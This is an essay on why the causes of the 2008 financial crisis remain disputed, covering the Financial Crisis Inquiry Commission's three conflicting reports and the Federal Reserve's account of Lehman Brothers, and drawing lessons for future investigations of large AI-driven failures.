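# Lessons from the Disputed Causes of the 2008 Financial Crisis for Investigating Large AI Failures

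## What happened in 2008 and why its causes are still disputed

The financial crisis of 2008 was the worst since the Great Depression of the 1930s. It began with losses on American home loans, grew into a panic among banks and their lenders, and contributed to a recession in which millions of people lost their jobs or homes. Official inquiries, political parties and economists have disagreed about its causes, and part of that dispute is still unresolved. Investigators of a large failure involving artificial intelligence (AI) will probably find, as in 2008, that many things went wrong together and that the people who know most about them have the most to lose from a full account.

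### From housing boom to recession

US house prices more than doubled on average between 1998 and 2006, according to Weinberg's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*, while household mortgage debt rose from 61% to 97% of gross domestic product (GDP). Credit was cheap. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had cut its main short-term interest rate to about 1% by mid-2003, and investors around the world wanted safe assets that paid a decent return. Lenders offered new kinds of mortgage to people with weak credit records or small deposits, including high-risk loans known as subprime.

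Securitisation tied these loans to the rest of the financial system. A lender sold its mortgages to a bank, which pooled them and sold investors the right to the borrowers' payments. The lender had collected its fee and passed on the risk, so it had less reason to care whether the borrower could pay. Banks cut each pool into slices. The top slice had first claim on the payments and the highest credit rating. The lower slices took the early losses and were hard to sell, so banks pooled them and cut up that pool as well. About 80% of the new slices got high ratings, according to *Origins of the Crisis*, by staff of the FDIC, the US deposit insurer. The rating agencies' models were based on years in which house prices had fallen in some states but never across the whole country, and a nationwide fall would hit all the slices at once.

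Many of the firms that held these securities had bought them with very short-term loans. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a firm sells a bond and promises to buy it back, usually the next day, at a slightly higher price. This is in effect an overnight loan with the bond as collateral. The borrower needs a willing lender every day, and a nervous lender can get out by declining to renew.

House prices peaked in 2006 and mortgage defaults rose. Rating agencies made more than 8,000 downgrades of mortgage-related and similar securities in 2007, eight times as many as the year before. That summer, lenders began to refuse mortgage bonds as collateral. Firms that could not renew their borrowing had to sell assets at steep discounts. Accounting rules required other firms to value similar assets at those prices, and the resulting losses forced more sales. In the spring of 2008, the Federal Reserve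 helped JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. In September, the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs) that bought and guaranteed home loans. Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank than Bear Stearns, then filed for bankruptcy, and a day later the Federal Reserve aided the insurer AIG.

The recession ran from December 2007 to June 2009. Rich's *The Great Recession* puts the fall in US GDP at 4.3% and peak unemployment at 10%. The net worth of households and nonprofit organisations fell from about $69 trillion to $55 trillion.

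### The rival explanations

Hardly anyone contests that sequence of events. The quarrel is over which parts of it mattered.

Congress created the ten-member Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to determine what caused the crisis, and in January 2011 its members delivered three conflicting reports. The six Democratic appointees, who formed the majority, called the crisis "avoidable". They argued that large firms had taken on too much risk with too little capital and too much overnight borrowing, and that regulators had failed to use powers they already had. They said the Federal Reserve could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could have made the big investment banks hold more capital.

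Peter Wallison, one of the four Republican appointees, blamed government housing policy. In 1992 Congress gave Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac goals for financing homes for people on lower incomes, and the housing department later raised them. Wallison argued that lenders competing for these borrowers let their standards fall until half of all US mortgages, 27 million loans, were subprime or otherwise risky. In *Dissenting Statement*, Wallison (2011) called this policy the "sine qua non" of the crisis, meaning that the crisis would not have happened without it. His argument depends heavily on the 27 million figure, which came from Edward Pinto, a former chief credit officer of Fannie Mae. Against the majority, Wallison pointed out that many ordinary banks also failed, even though they had been strictly regulated since 1991.

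The other three Republican appointees thought both explanations were too simple. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011) listed ten essential causes, including a worldwide credit bubble, bad mortgages, careless ratings and the panic itself. They criticised people who blamed a single cause, and also the majority for listing everything that had gone wrong as if it were all important.

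Hennessey and his two colleagues looked at the same foreign housing markets as Wallison and drew the opposite conclusion. Wallison observed that other countries had housing bubbles, some of them larger, but that mortgage losses there were small when the bubbles burst. He concluded that the peculiar quality of American loans must have made the difference. Hennessey and colleagues observed that Britain, Spain and Ireland had bubbles without American housing policy, and that large financial firms failed in Iceland, Germany and Britain under quite different rules. They concluded that nothing peculiar to America could be enough to explain the crisis. The two sides disagreed partly because Wallison was looking at losses on home loans, while the other three were looking at failures of financial firms.

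Another group of explanations starts with low interest rates. The economist John Taylor had proposed a formula, now called the Taylor rule, that calculates a sensible interest rate from inflation and economic output. From 2002 to 2006, the Federal Reserve kept its rate well below what the formula implied. *The Financial Crisis and the Policy Responses* (Taylor, 2008) describes a statistical model of how interest rates affect the number of new homes that builders start. When the formula's rates were used instead of the actual ones, the model produced a much smaller boom and bust. Taylor also pointed to Europe, where Spain's rates were furthest below the formula and its housing boom was the biggest, while Austria had the smallest gap and the smallest boom.

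Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman during the crisis, instead attributed cheap credit to savers in emerging economies, who were lending their surpluses abroad and pushing interest rates down everywhere. Taylor replied that world saving was low in 2002–2004 as a share of world output, and that an equal shortfall in the United States offset the surplus elsewhere. Hennessey and colleagues favored Bernanke's explanation, adding that investors had become willing to accept less reward for risk. They thought the Federal Reserve might have amplified the bubble but did not cause it.

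### Attribution, blame and the counterfactual test

Attribution is a claim about what caused an event and how much each cause mattered, while blame is a claim about who acted wrongly. Nearly ten years after the crisis, the University of Chicago's business school asked panels of American and European economists to weigh twelve possible causes and published the averages in *What Contributed Most to the Financial Crisis?*. Darrell Duffie of Stanford wrote that "causes and responsibilities are related but not the same" in a comment he added to the vote, which the Kent Clark Center published.

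Identifying what caused the crisis is different from deciding who deserves blame. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) argued that borrowers and investors mostly made reasonable decisions given their beliefs about future house prices, but that those beliefs were far too optimistic. If that is right, a main cause of the crisis was an honest mistake with no obvious culprit. Conversely, a mortgage broker may deserve prison for a fraud too small to have affected the outcome.

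People usually identify the causes of an event with a counterfactual test, by considering whether the event would have happened, or been as bad, if one factor had been different. Wallison used this test explicitly, defining the significant causes as "the ones without which history would have been different". Taylor's model is a numerical version of the test.

Suppose a bank has capital of 4, meaning that its assets exceed its debts by 4. It loses 6 and fails. It would have survived if it had started with capital of 8, or if it had lost only 3. A critic of the bank's supervisors can truthfully say that the bank would not have failed without such thin capital, and a critic of its lending can say the same about the bad loans without contradicting the first. The test does not show what share of the failure each factor caused, because each factor passes the test for the whole failure, and adding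 them up would explain 200% of it.

The result also depends on the size of the imagined change. Raising capital to 5 would not have saved this bank, and neither would cutting losses to 5. Someone who wants to clear the supervisors of blame can test a small rise in capital against a large cut in losses, and accurately report that only the cut in losses made a difference.

José Scheinkman of Princeton made the capital argument in his answer to the Chicago survey. He wrote that inflated house prices would have collapsed anyway, but with much milder consequences if financial firms had held less housing risk or if regulators and rating agencies had done their jobs. Wallison could accept this and still maintain that without the risky loans there would have been no large losses to spread. Both arguments can be right, but much of the public debate has treated them as incompatible.

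### Why the explanations have not converged

The dispute has lasted so long for political as well as logical reasons, and it became political early. Partisan capture means choosing or framing an explanation because it serves a party's or faction's policy aims, and both sides have accused each other of it. Wallison wrote that the majority had looked only for facts to support what it already believed. The House Oversight Democrats (2011), in a report that was itself partisan, presented the housing-policy explanation alongside Republican efforts to repeal the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The political scientist Philip Wallach gave what is probably the fairest description when he told a conference that many commentators are certain of the prescription and work backwards to the diagnosis (in Pollock, 2016, *Sizing Up the FCIC Report Five Years Later*).

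Their diagnoses may still be correct, since a party can back a correct explanation for bad reasons. Not everyone's explanation follows party lines, either. One witness, in testimony that the libertarian Cato Institute published, rejected the "extreme partisan narratives" on both sides and blamed securitisation and badly designed capital rules.

Institutions had their own reasons to prefer some explanations. Self-exculpation is an explanation by an implicated institution that reduces its own responsibility, whether or not it is true. The commission's majority warned that people on Wall Street and in Washington would suggest that no one could have foreseen the crisis. Wallach found that the leading officials of the time similarly described the escalation as unpredictable and said that only their agility had contained it. Bernanke and Alan Greenspan, his predecessor as Federal Reserve chairman,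 both rejected Taylor's charge that their interest rates had caused the boom. Because they were defending their own decisions, investigators have reason to check their defence against independent evidence, but not to dismiss it.

Horvath, Jawadi and Rothman (2024), in *Off-track monetary policy and housing*, re-examined the model that Taylor first presented in 2007, when he blamed low interest rates for the housing boom. The model's errors in predicting house prices followed a pattern from one quarter to the next, which suggested that it had left something out. Once they corrected for this, the model no longer reproduced the boom. They then built a version that tracked both boom and bust, partly by adding a measure of financial uncertainty. In that version, higher interest rates would have moderated the boom in building, but a steep fall would still have followed, and house prices would have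 changed much less than building did. This gave the central bankers' defence some support, 17 years after Taylor's accusation, but it did not settle the question. Horvath and colleagues describe the wider research as mixed.

Researchers do narrow the range of defensible answers, but this takes them decades, while legislators act within months. Brookings' *Telling the Narrative of the Financial Crisis*, written during the crisis, set out three competing stories, blaming the government, Wall Street or everyone. In 2016 Wallach still saw no consensus.

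The Chicago survey suggests that economists lean towards blaming flawed regulation and supervision, which ranked first of twelve factors with an average of 4.37 out of 5. Government housing subsidies came ninth, imbalances in saving and investment tenth, and loose monetary policy eleventh. These are the causes that Wallison, Bernanke and Taylor respectively emphasize. But some respondents rated these lower-ranked causes highly. Duffie gave housing subsidies a 5, the same mark as regulation. Franklin Allen of Imperial College London, whose vote is in the Kent Clark Center's list for the European panel, gave loose monetary policy a 5 and the saving imbalances a 1. A poll also measures only what experts believe, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether they are right.

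### What would count as an AI-driven failure

A systemic failure spreads through links or shared weaknesses until it harms many institutions or people at once. It is AI-driven if it would not have happened, or would have been far smaller, without the behaviour of AI systems. The AI need not be the only cause or the biggest. If trading systems at many firms ran on the same AI model and all sold at the same moment, the resulting crash would count as AI-driven even if thin capital at the banks had made it worse.

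The commission's majority said the 2008 crisis was not the result of "computer models gone haywire". But they also criticised firms for letting mathematical models replace judgment, and the rating agencies' models failed to account for the danger of a nationwide fall in house prices. After an AI failure, people would have a similar argument over whether the system or those relying on it went wrong. Both errors could have been necessary for the failure to happen.

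No AI-driven systemic failure on the scale of 2008 appears to have occurred by early December 2026, and recent coverage consists of warnings. In an October opinion column in The Straits Times, *The next financial crisis could start with an algorithm* (2026), Hari Suciono described the risk of a faulty AI model setting off a chain reaction across banks and borders. Hale (2026), in *Lack of promised profit could tank the global economy*, reported the International Monetary Fund's fear of a bust if AI investments fail to pay off. That would be a failure of investors' judgment about AI, and the systems themselves might still work perfectly well. Some warnings cover both kinds of risk. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, reported that the international Financial Stability Board and regulators in the United States and Canada had each flagged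 AI as a threat to stability, citing stretched share valuations and borrowing by small investors alongside weaknesses in cyber security. A wave of attacks by AI systems on banks could fall within the definition, but a price bust would not.

It helps to plan how to establish the causes of a large AI failure before one happens. Investigators can examine a log of what an AI system did only if someone arranged to keep it. Rules about who investigates, and with what powers, are also easier to agree on while nobody knows whose product will be under suspicion. After the 2008 crisis, President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, six months before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported, so each explanation its members published also served as an argument for keeping or repealing the law.

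## The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and its three reports

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had a legal mandate, a paid staff and access to bank records that no outside economist could get, but its ten members still could not agree on what had caused the crisis. The question was already hard, and Congress made it harder by how it chose the members and timed their work.

### How Congress designed the commission

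In April 2009 Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, told the Commonwealth Club of California that three-quarters of the country wanted an investigation of what had happened on Wall Street. A month later Congress created the commission through the Fraud Enforcement and Recovery Act. The fullest account of what followed is Perino's *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and the Politics of Governmental Investigations* (2012), which argues that Congress hobbled the inquiry from the start.

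Pelosi and Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, each picked three members, and the Republican minority leaders, John Boehner and Mitch McConnell, picked four between them. One of the six Democratic choices was an independent, although the six are usually all called Democrats. The chairman and vice chairman had to come from different parties. Phil Angelides, a former treasurer of California, became chairman, and Bill Thomas, a former Republican congressman, became vice chairman.

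Supporters of an outside commission had said that Congress should not investigate itself. Senator Johnny Isakson said that would be like appointing AIG's board to explain what went wrong at AIG. But as Perino points out, Congress still picked the investigators.

The Congressional Research Service had warned weeks earlier that equal numbers from each party could encourage partisanship on a commission with a partisan subject. Thomas thought a six-to-four split was worse, because any six votes could approve a report and the six-member majority never needed his. "The math is simple," he told a House committee in February 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top Republican on financial crisis panel slams it for partisanship* (2011).

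The commission's terms of reference, the written limits on what an inquiry may examine, were very broad. Congress listed 22 topics, including fraud, short-selling, executive pay and the global imbalance of savings, and also asked why each major financial institution had failed or needed a rescue. Congress provided $8 million for the inquiry. The investigation of the Challenger space shuttle accident had cost $175 million in 1986, though $100 million of that went on searching for debris. The commissioners agreed in November 2009 that they needed more money, and Congress added $1.8 million the following July.

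The law set a deadline of 15 December 2010, about 19 months after it passed. The commission did not name 14 of its senior staff until December 2009, when more than a third of that time had gone. To save time and money, it borrowed people from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, all of which it was supposed to investigate. Wendy Edelberg, who became executive director, was an economist on loan from the Federal Reserve. Perino found no evidence that the borrowed staff did poor work, but some of them expected to return to their agencies, which gave outsiders reason to question their impartiality.

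### Getting documents out of the banks

The commission could issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, if the chairman and vice chairman agreed. Otherwise it needed a majority vote that included at least one Republican appointee. The four Republican appointees could therefore block any subpoena if they all opposed it. An earlier Senate version of the legislation had no such limit. The House copied it from a bill by Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman who later investigated the commission.

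Perino gives no example of a subpoena that the Republicans blocked. Angelides was reluctant to issue them anyway, and announced early on that he preferred voluntary cooperation. The commission issued its first subpoena, to the rating agency Moody's, in April 2010, nearly a year after the commission began.

By that point Goldman Sachs had been stalling since January. It then sent the commission five terabytes of data, equivalent to several billion pages, with no index. Staff who searched it found that key documents seemed to be missing. Thomas called the bank's behaviour "deliberate and disruptive", and in June the commission issued a subpoena. Goldman promptly began to schedule interviews it had put off for months, but by August Angelides was complaining about delays again.

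Banks receive subpoenas regularly, and Perino is surely right that the commission should have issued them routinely from the beginning. The Goldman episode shows that a firm can hand over a huge quantity of records without giving investigators much real access, and an AI company could do the same with server logs.

The power also did not extend outside the United States. In March 2010 Thomas's assistant wrote that the commission would question Deutsche Bank, UBS and other foreign banks but could not push them hard, because "we don't have the stick". This limit matters because three of the dissenters later made an argument that depended on what had happened abroad.

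On the day the report came out, Angelides said in PBS NewsHour's *Financial Crisis Commission Divided Over Causes, Culprits Behind Meltdown* that the commission had conducted 700 interviews, held 19 public hearings and reviewed millions of pages of documents.

### The breakdown

The commissioners never settled what the hearings were for. Angelides promised a definitive history, but he also said he wanted to examine the "greed, stupidity, hubris and outright corruption" of the financial industry. At the first hearing, in January 2010, members questioned the chief executives of four big banks. Peter Wallison, the Republican appointee who blamed housing policy for the crisis, called the hearing a "fiasco". He complained that the chairman's choice of hearings was steering the investigation, and thought the staff's findings should have determined what the hearings covered.

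Some Republicans described Angelides as an inflexible micromanager. Another complaint concerns Countrywide, a big subprime lender, and its chief executive, Angelo Mozilo. Two staff members reportedly proposed investigating them, but Angelides reportedly ruled out calling Mozilo to public hearings, and both staff members eventually resigned. If the story is true, it counts against the view that Angelides was out to find villains.

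In November 2010 the commission voted along party lines to miss its deadline and report in January. The American Prospect (2010), relaying a story by the journalist Shahien Nasiripour, reported that all four Republicans later voted at a private meeting to keep the terms "Wall Street", "shadow banking", "interconnection" and "deregulation" out of the report. Brooksley Born, one of the six members who voted against the proposal, confirmed the vote.

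HuffPost published an indignant reply from the Republican side, who denied that they had wanted to ban the terms "Wall Street" and "shadow banking". They said they had asked only for precision, because the drafts had used "Wall Street" for Countrywide, a mortgage lender, and "shadow banking" for any financial institution, including insurers.

Both accounts could be accurate, since a request for precision may well have led to a vote to strike the words. The quarrel mattered because the words implied conclusions about what caused the crisis. Calling Countrywide "Wall Street" attributes its bad loans to the investment banks, and "deregulation" presupposes that the government had removed rules that would have helped. The commissioners needed to agree on what such terms meant before they argued about causes, but they were still discussing changes to the glossary in January 2011.

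On 6 December the commission limited each dissenter to nine pages in the commercial edition of the report but set no limit in the official one. On 15 December, the original deadline, the four Republicans published a nine-page "primer" on the causes of the crisis. Prospect's *Financial crisis* (2010), a hostile commentary, summed it up as blaming the government for everything. The commission adopted the majority report by six votes to four on 23 December.

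The minutes of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) show how the commissioners were getting along by then. On 6 January, Thomas noted that the book had grown by 50 pages and asked whether the dissenters could have ten pages each instead of nine. Angelides thought the number was set. They then argued about whether the word "report" included the dissents.

Thomas later complained that the minority first saw the majority's findings and conclusions four days before the final vote. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, another Republican appointee, told PBS NewsHour that drafts he objected to would come back looking the same. Angelides replied that every member had been able to comment and take part.

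At the 2016 conference whose proceedings Pollock edited, Holtz-Eakin recalled that the ten commissioners spent a full day in a room while Angelides urged them to reach a consensus but refused to change his own position. He advised future commissions to appoint a chief of staff good enough to be a commissioner, who would write a draft and take it to each member in turn to find out where they agree.

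### The leaked emails

Issa had demanded the commission's internal documents to investigate mismanagement and bias among the Democrats. His committee, House Oversight, obtained more than 400,000 of them. The committee's Democrats then used them against the Republicans in *An Examination of Attacks Against the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2011), written by their staff.

The most damaging email was sent on 3 November 2010, the day after Republicans won control of the House. In it, Wallison told Holtz-Eakin it was very important that their separate statements "not undermine the ability of the new House GOP" to change or repeal the Dodd-Frank Act. This strongly suggests that he was not concerned only with the causes of the crisis, although he had blamed housing policy since 2008, well before the Act existed.

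Wallison had also given a confidential staff memo to Edward Pinto, the source of his figures on risky loans. The memo compared Pinto's analysis with unpublished data from the Federal Reserve. The commission's general counsel concluded that Wallison had broken the ethics rules and a written agreement with the Federal Reserve. Wallison had told his fellow commissioners in an email what he was doing, so he evidently saw nothing shameful in it. Researchers normally get to answer criticism of their work, and a better-run inquiry would have found a way for Pinto to respond without seeing other people's confidential data.

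Thomas's assistant sent inside information, including draft outlines and discussions about witnesses, to Alex Brill, a consultant who also worked for Thomas's law firm. When Brill mentioned a friend who represented Citigroup, the assistant told him how the bank was likely to come across at an upcoming hearing. The documents do not show whether Brill passed any of this on.

Wallison answered in Institutional Economics' *How the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Suppressed Dissent* that Angelides had intended from the start to blame greed and lax regulation, and to clear government housing policy of any significant responsibility. Perino also advised caution about the emails, because the Democratic staff had chosen which ones to quote and had not released the rest.

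Wallison complained to Congress that the other commissioners never received Pinto's research, but he had emailed Pinto's memos to all of them himself in March 2010, according to a staff summary quoted by the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff. The commission's staff spent about 12 hours in interviews and meetings with Pinto and at least 20 hours on his documents and data, and concluded that his analysis probably rested on faulty premises.

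But the same summary contains a better argument for Wallison's position than the one he made. An analyst had begun assembling records of individual loans, which would have allowed a more direct test of how many were risky when lenders made them. The commission stopped this work as infeasible and decided its earlier analysis was good enough.

### What each report counted as a cause

The Yale Journal on Regulation lists the majority's findings. Six are general and include failures of regulation, corporate governance and ethics, as well as excessive borrowing and an unprepared government. The others concern particular parts of the financial system, such as mortgage lending and securitisation, derivatives traded privately between firms, and credit ratings.

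The majority's main test was whether people could have prevented the harm. Discussing the Federal Reserve's failure to set mortgage standards, Angelides told PBS NewsHour that the rules it adopted in 2001 covered only 1% of subprime loans. This is strong evidence that the Fed missed an opportunity, but weaker evidence of how much smaller the crisis would have been with better rules.

The law required the commission to report findings on causes, so readers have to infer the majority's policy views from what it criticized. Angelides mentioned uncontrolled lending, the deregulation of derivatives and a lightly supervised $13 trillion shadow banking system. These criticisms imply support for tighter rules in all three areas, which is broadly what Congress had just enacted.

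Hennessey and colleagues, the three Republicans who dissented together, applied a stricter test, rejecting any factor that was not needed to explain the crisis. This ruled out a favourite explanation of each party: the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in poorer areas, and the repeal of the Glass-Steagall law, which had separated commercial from investment banking. They also dismissed derivatives not linked to credit.

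Their comparison with bank failures in Europe has a weakness that they partly acknowledged. Some German banks failed or struggled after taking on large amounts of American housing risk, so their troubles were partly caused by American mortgages and weren't independent evidence. The three noted that not all the failed foreign firms had bet solely on US housing. To make the argument, they would have needed to separate foreign banks' losses on American loans from their other losses, but the commission had no power to compel foreign banks to help.

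Their list of ten causes is also less disciplined than they suggested. The tenth, that the financial crisis caused the economic crisis, helps to explain the recession but not the financial crisis.

In their dissent, commissioners Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas distinguished contagion from a common shock, and the distinction is useful whichever report is right about the causes of the crisis. In contagion, a firm collapses and imposes losses on the firms it owes money to. In a common shock, unconnected firms fail at the same time because they have all made the same bet. Limiting the links between firms would help with contagion but not with a common shock. Firms that shared one faulty AI model would be exposed to a common shock.

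The three rejected both "too little regulation" and "too much regulation" as explanations, and put more emphasis on weak international standards for capital and ready cash. In 2016 Holtz-Eakin welcomed the higher capital requirements that followed the crisis. He opposed the Volcker Rule, a limit on banks' trading for their own profit, because he thought bad lending, not trading, had caused the crisis.

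Wallison's dissent gave the simplest explanation and the most definite policy recommendation. He wrote that the government should have reduced or ended its involvement in the mortgage market, and that Dodd-Frank was unnecessary. Holtz-Eakin told PBS NewsHour that he didn't join Wallison because government policy was not the only thing driving bad lending, and because the losses on bad mortgages were not big enough by themselves to cause the crisis. He said the crisis also required rating agencies that mispriced the loans, and a panic in which firms feared that their trading partners were insolvent.

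The majority and the three joint dissenters still agreed on much. PBS NewsHour's *Financial Crisis Commission Does Strike Some Common Ground* (2011) noted that both criticised mortgage lenders, the securitisation of bad loans and the rating agencies in similar terms. Both also thought that the managers of large firms had handled risk terribly. Angelides and Holtz-Eakin each gave the example that AIG had not understood its own exposure. Holtz-Eakin said the explanations were not mutually exclusive. If the commissioners had voted on the facts before voting on how to rank the causes, they could probably have published a long history they all agreed on, with a short section on where they disagreed.

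### How much of the split was about party?

Every commissioner appointed by a Democratic leader voted for the majority report, and no Republican appointee did. The ten commissioners would have been very unlikely to split this way if they had only weighed the evidence.

But party is a much worse predictor of what the dissenters said. Three of the four Republicans rejected the explanation most useful to their party. Holtz-Eakin wrote privately to Thomas that Wallison "overplays the mortgage issue". Thomas's assistant hoped to win Pinto over so that Wallison would "really be sitting alone on this one", and Brill wondered whether Wallison was just "a parrot for pinto". All four Republicans had signed the primer in December, but six weeks later they could not agree on a single dissent.

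The members did not always split along party lines, although Thomas told Congress that "when it came down to the crunch, all the votes were 6-4". At the meeting of 23 December, every vote was unanimous except the one on the report. Eight days earlier, Holtz-Eakin and Wallison had joined the Democratic appointees in letting Angelides issue press releases over Thomas's objection. Holtz-Eakin testified that for most of the inquiry he had seen ten people with different views who were willing to look at the data, and that the partisanship came late. Hennessey and colleagues complimented the staff on their investigative work and said it had helped to shape their own conclusions, which suggests that they did not think the investigation was rigged.

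The timing of the Dodd-Frank Act probably damaged the commission more than the personalities involved did. At the commission's first public meeting, Wallison said Congress should learn the causes of the crisis before legislating. Born and Bob Graham, both Democratic appointees, urged Congress not to wait. Perino argues that waiting until 2011 would have prevented the reform, because Republicans had taken the House by then. He is very likely right, but because Congress acted first, the commission had no law to inform. Holtz-Eakin concluded in 2016 that the commission's real purpose had always been to deal with the politics of the crisis.

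A unanimous report would not necessarily have been better. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 had a similar design, with little money at first, weak subpoena powers and members chosen by party leaders, and all its members signed one widely praised report. Perino attributes this unanimity to the chairman, Thomas Kean, and to the political danger of appearing to exploit the attacks. But the members also reached agreement partly by declining to hold individuals responsible.

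An earlier commission investigated the collapse of American savings and loan institutions. Its members disagreed about how much fraud had contributed, and compromised on a statement that it could not have caused more than 10–15% of the losses. William Black, the deputy staff director, later said that the number "was made up". The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's three reports openly contradict one another, but they are more useful to readers than a figure invented to reach agreement.

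### The Pecora comparison

Angelides said he kept Ferdinand Pecora's memoirs on his bedside table. Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, had led the Senate's investigation of Wall Street during the Great Depression. For sixteen months he questioned leading bankers in public about stock manipulation, tax dodging and the sale of shoddy securities. His budget was $180,000, which after adjusting for inflation was about 30% of the budget of Angelides's commission.

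Pecora needed only the committee chairman's permission to issue a subpoena, and he used the power freely. He based each hearing on research into the firm's records and kept asking questions until he had a coherent story. Members of the 2009 commission, by contrast, took turns asking long questions and often changed the subject without pressing a witness who had dodged the previous question.

His work helped Congress pass the Banking Act and the Securities Act in 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act in 1934. "We built completely on his work," said James Landis, who played a major role in both securities laws. The commission had no discernible influence on Dodd-Frank.

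Perino, who wrote a book about Pecora, treats this as a contrast between success and failure, which is right if the measure is political effect. Pecora's hearings created the public support that President Roosevelt wanted for financial reform, but Pecora was not trying to find out what had caused the Depression, which economists still debate. A prosecutor who sets out to discredit bankers has no reason to dwell on evidence that points to the central bank or to bad luck. An inquiry into causes could copy Pecora's use of subpoenas and his preparation, but adopting his purpose would hinder it. Angelides wanted to be both prosecutor and historian, which made it easy for the Republicans to distrust his history of the crisis.

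### The reception and the archive

The House Financial Services Committee split along party lines over the report at its hearing in February 2011. Representative Patrick McHenry, a Republican, said that three opinions from ten commissioners cast doubt on the majority's objectivity. Angelides countered that the report was selling well as a book and might reach number ten on the New York Times bestseller list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top Republican decries ‘partisan environment’ of financial crisis inquiry* (2011).

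The commission's most lasting achievement is its archive. It published nearly 2,000 documents and more than 300 interviews, as recordings, transcripts or summaries, on a website that Stanford University took over. The commissioners had unanimously approved the procedure for releasing confidential material, though they disagreed about much else. The general counsel had also prepared for publication. The commission had signed at least 69 confidentiality agreements with firms and agencies, and every one let it publish what it thought appropriate if the chairman and vice chairman agreed or a majority voted for it.

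Bank regulators objected. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said that releasing its examination reports would disrupt future examinations, could destabilise the banks concerned and would encourage lawsuits. These are serious concerns, because examiners depend on banks to be candid. But when Issa's committee asked the agency in 2011 what difficulties it had actually run into, the agency cited nothing specific.

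The records published by the commission let readers compare the account of Citigroup's former chief executive with what the bank's supervisors wrote at the time. The executive told the commission that the bank's difficulties in 2008 were "not a fundamental situation" and blamed perception. But in a February 2008 letter, the Comptroller's examiners told Citigroup that its board and senior management had failed to ensure effective control of risk. They also found that the bank had relied too heavily on credit ratings. Two months later the Federal Reserve Bank of New York downgraded Citigroup and said it intended to take enforcement action.

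Holtz-Eakin told PBS NewsHour on the day of publication that he was proud of the archive and expected someone to use it years later to produce yet another explanation. Fewer than half of the 700 interviews that Angelides counted have been published. The commission sent its records to the National Archives, where they were closed for five years, until 2016.

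## The Federal Reserve's account of why Lehman Brothers was not rescued

In 2008 the Federal Reserve lent money to keep Bear Stearns and AIG out of bankruptcy, but it refused to do the same for Lehman Brothers, which filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. Fed officials have since maintained that the law left them no choice. They had an interest in saying so, because many economists think the bankruptcy made the crisis much worse. But two investigations obtained emails and memos from inside the Fed, so outsiders can compare the explanation with what officials wrote at the time.

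### The official account

The Fed normally lends only to banks that take deposits. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allowed it to lend to other firms in an emergency if they could not borrow elsewhere and the loan was "secured to the satisfaction of the Reserve Bank" that made it. Security usually means collateral, and Ben Bernanke has said many times that Lehman did not have enough.

Thomas Baxter was general counsel of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which would have made any loan to Lehman. He testified to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, in *Too Big to Fail* (Baxter, 2010), that officials had hoped the British bank Barclays would buy Lehman while a group of other banks financed about $30 billion of its worst assets. The plan collapsed on Sunday 14 September because Barclays could not guarantee Lehman's trading debts without a shareholder vote, which the British authorities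 would not waive. Baxter said the Fed had no power to give such a guarantee itself, because it would have been "naked", meaning unsecured and unlimited. He also said a loan to Lehman's parent company would have been useless because creditors were already rushing to get their money out.

The Federal Reserve's account mixes the claim that Lehman's collateral was too small with the claim that officials refused the loan for that reason. Either could be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

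### How the explanation changed

The economist Laurence Ball pointed out in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016) that the officials did not give this explanation at first. On the day of the bankruptcy, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told reporters, "I never once considered it appropriate to put taxpayer money on the line." Eight days later, Bernanke told the Senate that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. He did not mention the law or collateral until a speech on 7 October.

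Bernanke told the commission in 2010 that he regretted not being "more straightforward" at first. In his 2015 memoir he wrote that he and Paulson had agreed in advance to be vague, because admitting that they could not save Lehman would have frightened the creditors of other weak firms. Paulson gave the same reason in a 2013 edition of his memoir, adding that Morgan Stanley might have failed within days. Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed in 2008, wrote in 2014 that officials did not believe Lehman had "anything close to the ability to repay us".

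The excuse is reasonable, since a central banker who says during a panic that he is powerless could easily start another run. The timing fits too. Bernanke changed his explanation four days after President Bush signed the law of 3 October giving the Treasury $700 billion to support financial firms, so the admission was less dangerous by then. But by their own account, the officials had been deliberately vague with Congress about why Lehman failed.

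### Was there enough collateral?

Ball started with Lehman's accounts for the end of August 2008, which showed assets of $600 billion, debts of $572 billion and equity of $28 billion. Some of the assets were overvalued, by roughly $15–30 billion according to estimates from Barclays, Bank of America and a team from three other banks, which had each examined Lehman's books before the bankruptcy. This puts Lehman's true equity between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion, close to the border of insolvency.

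Section 13(3) did not require a borrower to be solvent until Congress changed it in 2010, so the question in 2008 was whether Lehman could pledge enough assets to cover the cash it needed. About $115 billion of its debt was unsecured and not due for at least a year, so those lenders could not demand early repayment. Ball considered the worst case, in which Lehman had to repay all its other debts at once and could not sell anything. Lehman would have needed to borrow $455 billion and would have had about $570 billion in assets to offer as collateral.

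The margin in this calculation equals Lehman's long-term debt plus its equity. Lehman would have run out of collateral only if it had been insolvent by more than $115 billion.

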